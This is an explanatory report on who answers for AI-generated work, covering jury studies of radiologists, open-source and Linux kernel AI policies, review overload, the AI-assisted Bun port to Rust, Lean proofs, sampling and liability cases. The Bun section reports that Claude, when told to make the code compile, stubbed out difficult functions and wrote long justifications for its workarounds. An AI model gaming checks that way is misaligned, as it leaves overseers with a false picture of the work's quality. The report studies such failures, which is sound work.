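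### When the AI saw what the doctor missed

Studies of mock jurors, who imagine they are deciding a lawsuit, examine blame in more detail. Most of these studies concern doctors who sign a diagnosis or order a treatment after seeing an AI system's assessment.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a story in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports how many of them held the radiologist liable:

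| What the AI system did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found what the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The case in the second row is the closest to signing an AI-written draft containing an error, since the doctor and the system made the same mistake. About half or more of the mock jurors still held the doctor liable.

Fewer participants held the radiologist liable after learning how often the system was wrong. When the researchers told them that half of the system's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overruling a correct alarm about a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the system both missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third once participants knew how often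 the system wrongly called a scan normal.

A doctor may have good reason to overrule an AI system. Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 Americans in March 2020 to test such a case for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In their experiment, a system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

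The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the system agreed with the dose, whichever dose it was. They gave the lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both the standard dose and the system's advice. German physicians also rated that doctor lowest, 0.72 points below one who gave the standard dose as the system advised.

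When the system recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings in all three groups. The evidence is weaker for the physician group, because it had only 248 people and its results are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for the doctor who accepted the advice.

### Looking at the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's team next tested whether how a radiologist works affects blame. The experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in 2026, and the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes its design. Penn State reports that the experiment used the brain-bleed case from the earlier study. In that case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist finds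 no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, which worsens the bleeding and leads to permanent brain damage.

Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the system's result, and 106 of them (75%) sided with the patient. The other 140 read that the radiologist had examined it twice, first without the system and then with its result, and 74 of them (53%) sided with the patient. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33.

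Participants could have blamed the radiologist more for looking twice, since the patient suffered the same harm in both versions and two readings gave two chances to find the bleed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. But deference is an odd explanation, because this radiologist overruled the machine. Participants more likely saw the first reading as evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion.

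The experiment doesn't show whether the order or the number of readings made the difference, because it changed both. A third group could have read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the system's result. If participants blamed that radiologist as much as the one who looked only once, the order would explain the difference. Testing this would be useful to anyone who signs AI-written work, since an official can write down her main points before she opens the draft.

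Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time it takes to read scans twice against the lower legal risk. The lower risk is not evidence that reading twice improves diagnosis, because the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times. If jurors assign less blame after any first reading, a hospital could protect itself by having radiologists glance at each scan for five seconds before opening the system's result.

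### What vignettes leave out

Participants in these experiments read that Robin skimmed the post, or that the radiologist looked at the scan twice. The public rarely knows such details. Residents who receive a false briefing about lead pipes, for example, know only who published it. If someone sues over the briefing, both sides will argue about how carefully the official read it, and she may have no record of her review.

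The mock jurors read a short account of a case and answered alone, whereas real American jurors also hear competing experts and discuss the case with one another. Tacconelli and colleagues told their mock jurors that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which the two sides often dispute in a real trial. Everyone who judged a doctor also knew that the patient had been harmed, and this knowledge can make a mistake seem easier to avoid than it was.

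A large sample doesn't make up for having only one story. The responses of the 282 people who read about the brain bleed are good evidence of how people react to that radiologist, but they can't show whether two readings would protect a pathologist, or a lawyer who plans her argument before asking a model for a brief. Many people also read carelessly. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their 2,291 American participants for not finishing the survey or failing its attention checks.

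Opinions about AI may have changed since these experiments. The first postcard study took place in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and people rated Robin in the summer of 2023. But one finding has lasted a few years. The Americans whom Tacconelli and colleagues recruited starting in 2023 judged doctors much as Tobia's participants had in 2020.

### Is the asymmetry a bias or a fair response?

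Suppose a host serves a bought cake to a guest with a nut allergy without reading the label. Nobody praises her baking if the cake is delicious, but people blame her if the guest ends up in hospital, even though she didn't bake it. These reactions are consistent because praise for a cake depends on who made it, while blame for serving it depends on whether the host took care.

Defenders of the asymmetry can say the same about Robin, who put little into the blog post but still had a duty to check it. The other evidence mostly supports them. People judged the novelist the same way whether the help came from a human or an AI, and they restored most of Robin's credit when the model had learned from Robin's own work. Withholding credit from Robin also fits Cao's view that having the final say over a work does not make someone its author.

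Even the extra blame in Britain may be fair. Skimming a post before publishing it is more careless when a model wrote it, because a person who writes by hand has thought about each sentence, while a person who uses a model has only skimmed them. On that view, the Americans and the Chinese were too lenient.

Critics of the asymmetry can point to someone who does much more than Robin, such as a journalist who has a model draft an article, then checks every source, replaces the weakest claims and can defend the rest. Ye warns that such a person can fully stand behind the work and still lose credit once colleagues learn about the AI. The colleagues can't see how much effort went into the article, so they may treat the use of AI as a sign of little effort. That judgement would be unfair, because it would stay the same however carefully the journalist worked.

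The asymmetry also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. If nobody knew that Robin had used a standard model, British participants would presumably have rated Robin as if Robin had written the post by hand, with 18.5 points more credit for the helpful post and 11.4 points less blame for the harmful one. But being found out can leave a person worse off, as it did the lawyer in *Fletcher*.

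The radiologists' cases are harder to classify. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is, which might explain why they blame a doctor so much for overruling it. The drop in blame after participants learned the error rate seems to support him. But if half of a system's alarms are false, a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again before giving the patient t-PA. The participants who still blamed the radiologist were not obviously biased, and some of the others may have given the error rate too much weight.

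The asymmetry seems fair to Robin, who did little work and little checking. We don't yet know whether people are also fair to careful reviewers. The experiment with two readings is the only one here that varied how the reviewer worked. Participants in it assigned less blame when the radiologist had looked first without the AI.

Researchers could test this for written work by adding a second version of Robin, who spends a day checking the post against its sources. If people gave this Robin more credit for the helpful post and less blame for the harmful one, they would be responding to the work Robin did. If this Robin still received about 20 points less credit than someone who wrote the post without AI and only skimmed it, the gap would be hard to explain except as a bias against AI.

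## Can a person vouch for work that nobody has read in full?

An official can read a water briefing in eight minutes, and a lawyer can read every case in a brief in about a day. But AI systems now write million-line programs and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The physicists Hardwig described could vouch for an experiment that none of them could check alone, because a person answered for each part. When an AI system has written every part, whoever releases the work has to rely on something else, such as tests, formal proofs, random samples or other AI systems.

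### Projects that want contributors to understand their code

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program by submitting a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Language models have made pull requests much easier to write, but maintainers still have to review them.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI. Of these policies, 92 allow contributors to use AI and 26 discourage it. Sixty require contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 require human oversight.

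Software projects that call for human oversight of AI-generated code mean quite different things by it. Under the policy of Ghostty, a terminal program, the "human-in-the-loop must fully understand all code", and people who can't explain their changes without an AI tool should not contribute. The Docusaurus project, whose software builds documentation websites, wants contributors to be able to explain every line. The Storybook project wants a real person behind every pull request, a condition that a contributor could meet without reading the code.

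Ghostty's rule is close to the standard that Mirończuk proposes for researchers, and a maintainer can check whether a contributor meets it by asking why a change works. The rule also limits how much anyone can honestly submit, which excludes a million lines that a model wrote last week. Hora and Robbes studied what the policies require, but not whether contributors comply.

Maintainers have a practical reason to insist on a person who understands the code. In The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, a maintainer admits that he skims pull requests and relies on tests to verify what the code does. He can do this because he trusts whoever worked on the change, and he doesn't extend that trust to a chatbot. The Zig programming language project bans AI-written contributions. Willison (2026) quotes Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, who regards reviewing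 a newcomer's code as an investment in a future colleague, so even a perfect pull request from a model would bring no return.

### What a Linux sign-off certifies

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The line certifies a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. According to Halfbuilt's *linux kernel ai coding assistant attribution rules*, the contributor attests that she has the right to submit the code, which she could truthfully do even if the code were full of bugs.

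The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must also review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the document grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and shipped with Linux 7.0. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for it, promised to write the rules down but not to enforce them. In the Linux 7.0 version, contributors were also asked to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model. Readers of a change with both lines can see who answers for it and which tool helped. The EU's labelling exception lets publishers withhold that information.

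The Linux kernel's instructions for AI bug-finding tools are useful to anyone who vouches for AI-generated work. They were written because maintainers had been losing too much time to unverified reports. A tool must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, then build and test its fix, and a person must submit the result. The tool must also state explicitly what it could not build or test, which helps the contributor avoid implying that untested work was tested.

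### When code arrives faster than people can read it

A rule that someone must review all the code depends on having enough reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

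The company roughly met its target after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
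| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, and that share hardly changed. When reviewers did engage with AI-authored code, those pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, so these reviewers were not obviously lax.

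Measures of quality stayed flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the measure leaves out outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's circumstances were also unusually favorable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

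Open-source records show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in open-source projects for AI research. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, but fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents. These people already had less of their work reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, when their rate was about 50%.

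AI review does not seem to have solved the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing a high volume of code. Its interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI reviewers because they are already overloaded, which would hide some of the benefit. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. When people were involved, they were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

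### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments, and kept having memory bugs, such as using memory after releasing it. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Bun's creator had Claude port, or translate, the whole program into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did it and discloses that he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

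The port took 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at five seconds a line would take one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Sumner relied on several other checks:

- **Tests.** Bun already had a large test suite written in a third language, so it worked on the new version too. On one version of Linux it made 1,386,826 individual comparisons in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms.
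- **AI reviewers.** Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it.
- **His own reading.** Sumner read the guide that told Claude how to translate each pattern, watched the output for problems, and compared a lot of the new code with the old. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running and that nobody had skipped them.

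The AI reviewers caught real bugs, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible. Bun called a library function that would close a connection later, but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

Sumner himself mostly supervised the process. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than fixing the code by hand, and the behaviour stopped within hours. This is a coarse form of stepwise supervision, since he approved stages and rules and left the individual lines to Claude.

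### What failed after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and then broke, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks for an expected result. In Bun's Zig code, that line also did some necessary work. Zig does this work in every build of the program, but Rust omits the command Claude chose, along with the work inside it, from the build that users receive. This sometimes broke a feature that refreshes a web page while a developer edits it.

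In another regression, Claude had written a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. A comment beside the value described it as a stand-in. The tests and both AI reviewers missed the error, but a person who read that line would probably have asked about it.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million unreviewed lines when it had not caught the bugs in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Bun's management, but the objection is good. By Sumner's own count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release, which was tested with the same suite, so a program can pass the suite and still have bugs.

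Passing tests can still be good evidence that a ported program does what the old one did, which is the main thing a port has to achieve. The old version provides the correct behavior to compare against. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds that the method needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A new program has no earlier version to check against, and if the same model writes both the program and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the requirements.

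Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. The cloud company Prisma ran a script that made the Zig version exceed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had already put the port into a widely used product.

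The number of later failures is harder to determine. Bun patched 36 security issues in the week of the merge, according to Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), and Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues of all kinds. Some of these issues may be older than the port, so neither figure measures how many failures it caused. The 19 regressions are only those noticed by July.

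### How Lean moves the reading from the proof to the statement

Checking a mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than running a test suite on a program. A program that passes a million tests can fail the next one because tests cover only particular cases, whereas a proof covers every case if each of its steps is valid.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Somebody translates the theorem and the definitions it depends on into Lean, and then a person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean. A small core program checks every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from the rules. People who don't trust that core program can recheck the proof with an independent one.

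Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions. This is true even if the proof is 50,000 lines long and ugly. A reviewer still has to read the statement and its definitions, because Lean can't check whether they express what the mathematician meant.

Suppose an accountant wants to prove that a budget never goes into deficit, and writes the theorem as "income minus spending is never less than zero". If she declares both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the proof checker Lean will accept a very short proof. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 minus 5 as 0. The theorem is therefore true whether or not spending exceeds income.

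A statement can also be true because nothing can meet its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no even primes greater than 2. Both mistakes are easy to see in a single line, but a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions. Mathematicians reduce the risk by using a shared library whose definitions many people have already worked with.

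The reviewer should also look for missing pieces. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and carry on. It warns about the step and can list every assumption a finished theorem uses, so a reviewer can find the gap without reading the proof.

### Checked and unchecked results in one release

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs. As The Next Web reported, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

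Manuscripts with a Lean proof need different reviewers from those without one. With a Lean proof, a specialist can compare the formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript, and should check that the manuscript doesn't claim more, for example by stating a result for all dimensions when the Lean theorem covers only three. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to follow the argument. If that took 20 hours per manuscript, 100 manuscripts would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

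So 722 is a count of manuscripts, not of established theorems. A gap in an informal proof affects that result and whatever builds on it, while a badly chosen definition could undermine every formal theorem that uses it, even if Lean correctly accepted all the proofs.

A Lean proof also does not establish whether a result is new or interesting, so someone who vouches for a manuscript as a contribution to mathematics still has to know the field.

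### What 300 clean letters can show

Much AI-generated work has no formal proof and consists of many separate items. Suppose the water department has a model write 10,000 letters, each telling one household what its water pipe is made of. Comparing a letter with the register takes two minutes, so checking them all would take 333 hours. The official picks 300 at random, checks them in ten hours and finds no serious errors.

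If a share *p* of the letters is wrong, the chance that 300 random letters are all correct is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A sample with no errors would therefore be unlikely if 1% or more of the letters were wrong, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives approximately the same bound.

Even if the sample contains no errors, the official can't rule out that about 1 per cent of the 10,000 households, or 100, will get a letter with a serious error. Some of those letters may tell people with lead pipes that they have none.

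Even that result depends on several assumptions:

- She drew the letters at random from the whole finished batch. The first 300 letters, or 300 from one district, would not do.
- She would recognise every serious error in a letter she checked. If she caught only 39%, as programmers did with silent defects, the bound would rise to about 2.5%, or 255 letters.
- She decided in advance what counts as serious.
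- Nobody changed the letters afterwards. The result doesn't carry over to next month's batch, especially if the department has switched models.

She also has to accept the result of her first sample. Suppose 1% of the letters are wrong, and whenever she finds an error she corrects that letter and draws 300 more. Each sample has about a 5% chance of being clean, so she is more likely than not to get a clean one within 14 attempts, even though nearly all the wrong letters are still in the batch. If her only sample contains one error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.6%, or 160 letters.

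Sampling works well for ruling out a large number of errors but poorly for ruling out a few. To be equally confident that the batch contains no bad letters, she would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000.

Random sampling suits letters because each one is right or wrong by itself. Three hundred random lines of Bun would reveal much less, since a bug often lies in how two distant pieces of code work together. Sampling steps from a proof could miss the one bad step that ruins it. Whole manuscripts can be sampled, though, because they are separate items. If experts read 60 chosen at random from the 722 and found every proof sound, the upper bound on the share with flawed proofs would be about 5%, or roughly 35 manuscripts. It would make more sense to use those 60 readings on the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

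### Why a second AI reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 letters overnight. A second AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the first, just as a second human reader may. Suppose each misses 10% of errors overall, but the second misses 60% of those the first missed. Then 6% of all errors get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were unrelated.

AI models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Two copies of one model have the same training, so if one is wrong about how a Rust command behaves, the other probably is too. Different models may have learned from much of the same text, and they may check a text against the same faulty source.

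Sumner removed one source of overlap by hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers, so that they could not adopt its justifications. The reviewers were still all Claude, and they missed the 19 regressions. A shared blind spot could explain this, but they could also have missed those bugs for unrelated reasons, and people might have missed them too.

A department could measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by planting 200 known errors in old letters and giving the letters to the first reviewer. If the first misses 20, the department can check how many of those the second finds. Finding 18 would suggest that the two fail in different ways, while finding only eight would mean that the second reviewer adds much less than its overall score implies.

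Adding a check that works differently usually helps more. A Rust compiler, a test and a comparison with the register can all fail, but their results don't depend on how convincing a sentence sounds. The official can also combine an AI reviewer with a sample. The AI reads every letter and flags the doubtful ones, and she personally checks those and 300 random letters that it passed. If the 300 random letters contain no errors, the 1% bound applies to all the letters the AI passed, whatever kinds of error it tends to miss.

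### What the signer can truthfully claim

A person who vouches for work that nobody has read in full can claim that it is right, that it passed a stated check, or that somebody followed a process. Each claim gives the reader something different to rely on.

| Work | What the signer can say | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A short patch that its contributor has read and can explain | "I believe this is right, and I can tell you why." | Errors she overlooked |
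| A theorem with a Lean proof, whose statement she has checked | "Lean accepted the proof, and the formal statement means what the paper claims." | Her reading of the definitions |
| The Bun port when Sumner merged it | "It passed the whole test suite on six platforms." | Anything the tests don't cover |
| 10,000 letters, of which she checked 300 | "We checked 300 at random and found no serious errors." | About 100 letters, or more if she misses errors |
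| A pull request that only an AI system has reviewed | "It went through our review process." | Anything the author and reviewer both got wrong |
| A manuscript that nobody has checked | "A model produced this, and we have not verified it." | The result itself |

The most useful claim for readers is that the work is right, and making that claim commits the signer to defending any part of the work. The Lean case comes closest to supporting such a claim for work that nobody has read in full, because the check covers every step and a person has to judge only a short text. Ghostty's policy supports it in the opposite way, by keeping out code that the contributor doesn't understand.

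The claim about a stated check is narrower, but outsiders can often verify it. Anyone with enough computing power can run Bun's tests or recheck a proof in Lean. The signer has to name the check, though, because "tested" could describe Bun's 60,624 tests or a single one.

Saying that someone followed a review process is only as informative as the process's record. If a department has measured how many errors its review misses, following that review is evidence of how reliable the work is. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a human approval without comment shows that someone clicked a button and perhaps read the code.

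A limited claim doesn't excuse a signer who knows that people will rely on more than it covers. A household that gets a letter about its pipe will assume the letter is right, and it can't tell from a footnote about 300 checked letters whether its own is one of the bad ones. The department could support that reliance by using an ordinary program to compare the pipe material in all 10,000 letters with the register. This would take seconds and leave the official's ten hours for checking the wording.

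Sumner instead limited how many people relied on the port at first. He merged it when he felt ready to commit to it, but said he was not yet confident enough to release it. Volunteers could try a preview, Claude Code adopted the port in June, and the first stable version came out in August. Each stage let the team look for regressions before more people depended on the code. The water department could likewise send its first 500 letters and wait for complaints, but people wrongly told that their pipes were safe would have little reason to complain.

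## How much responsibility belongs to employers, developers and the AI system?

A signer rarely decides how many drafts she gets, which tool writes them or how long she has to check each one. Her employer and the tool's developer make most of those decisions. If a false statement gets through, the person it harms may therefore have a claim against one of them.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator who takes the blame can protect an automated system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

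One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

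Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to explanations that leave out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose an insurance company tells an employee to approve 200 AI-written letters to customers every day. If she works eight hours without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each letter. A 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read, which leaves her 69 seconds to check it. If each letter contains three facts that take two minutes each to look up, a proper review takes 7.25 minutes, so she could review 66 letters a day. Reviewing all 200 would take just over 24 hours, or about a full day's work for three people.

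Suppose that ten of the 200 letters contain a serious error and she catches half of them. Five bad letters go out each day with her approval, or about 1,100 in a year of 220 working days. Her employer set the quota, so it can predict roughly how many bad letters will go out, though nobody can predict which ones. That is a good reason to hold the employer responsible for the total, even if she was careless with a particular letter.

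Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* reports similar complaints from managers in New Zealand. The person who drafted a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. With AI, those shares have roughly swapped, because someone with no expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Overloaded reviewers sometimes let errors go. The figures are impressions from a panel discussion rather than measurements.

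Tate and Yang also warn that when expert reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior staff who trust the output more and approve it faster. A manager who counts only approvals per day would mistake the faster approvals for an improvement.

### What the employer owes the reviewer

An employer that wants a reviewer's approval to mean something has to give her enough time for a real review. It could time a few experienced employees as they each review 20 letters with no time limit, then base the quota on the results. If it insists on a quota of 200, it could have ordinary software check every amount and policy number against its records, and ask her to judge only whether each letter answers the customer's question. Her approval should then cover only that judgment.

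She also needs training in the errors this system makes and access to the records that would expose them. Feedback seems to help, since the programmers who learned which hidden defects they had missed went on to fix more of them. But even with training, she can't do seven minutes of checking in 2.4 minutes.

The reviewer can truly refuse a letter only if it then stays unsent and the rejection doesn't count against her. Suppose she rejects 30 letters and the employer sends her 30 more so that she still approves 200 that day. Even at the quota's pace of 2.4 minutes per letter, the replacements add 72 minutes to her work, and she will soon learn to reject fewer.

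In the United States, Britain and many other countries, an employer is liable to outsiders for employees' negligence in the course of their work. A customer who loses money because of a false letter can usually sue the company without suing the reviewer. The company can still dismiss the reviewer, and a licensed professional may also face a regulator, as the lawyer who signed the briefs in *LNU* did.

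### Companies that speak through a chatbot or a report

Some companies have no reviewer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply up to 90 days after buying the ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that correctly ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

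In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also excuse it from liability for anything its human staff tell customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 difference in fares plus interest and fees.

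Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, but Rivers did not require the chatbot to be perfect. The airline offered no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have been enough. It also doesn't bind other courts. Still, if an airline is responsible for a reply that no employee saw, it can hardly deny responsibility for one that an employee approved.

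A business customer can also rely on its contract. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the Australian government the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The contract was for a report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. A university researcher had found that the report cited publications that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and kept its recommendations.

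A contract lets the client hold the firm responsible without finding out which employee should have caught the errors. However, Deloitte repaid the money by agreement, so no court decided how much checking a consultancy owes its clients. A contract normally protects only the parties to it, so a welfare recipient who lost a payment because of bad advice in such a report would have no right to a refund from the consultancy.

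### Suing the developer for a false statement

Developers have so far had more success than Air Canada in avoiding liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters faced a claim of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial on three separate grounds, which Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains:

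- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen the warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up and realised within 90 minutes that the claim was false.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable publisher. As a public figure he also had to show actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.
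- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The court refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for releasing a model that it knew would make mistakes. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a developer would be liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent errors.

Riehl checked the false claim, as a good reviewer should, and did not publish it. If he had, Walters could have sued him. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by AEI, an American think tank, require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy". The ruling gave weight to such warnings, and a developer that relies on them in effect leaves the checking to whoever vouches for the work. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight once people routinely trust AI.

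A later case, *Starbuck v. Google*, is testing that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed on 24 July 2026. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely described him as having a criminal record and facing accusations of sexual assault. The judge distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, and she left the effect of Google's warnings for later. She has not found Google liable, and at this stage Starbuck's allegations only had to be conceivable. One of them relied on a statement generated by Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received false claims about him.

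Other claimants allege the kind of loss that Walters lacked. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes a solar contractor whose customers cancelled contracts after reportedly seeing, in Google searches, the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company.

American law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this protection does not cover an AI company whose system composes an accusation that nobody else had made.

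A Munich court reached a similar view under German law. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that two publishers ran subscription scams. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had confused the publishers with other companies. The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. Google argued that users could check the links. The judges replied that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

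They also worried about a legal version of the responsibility gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claim, so if they could not sue Google either, they might have had no legal remedy. Google plans to appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to attribute AI-generated search summaries to the company running the search engine. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin court's reasoning that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. But both courts could be right about the claims before them, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, and the court there asked whether the summary was the company's own commercial communication.

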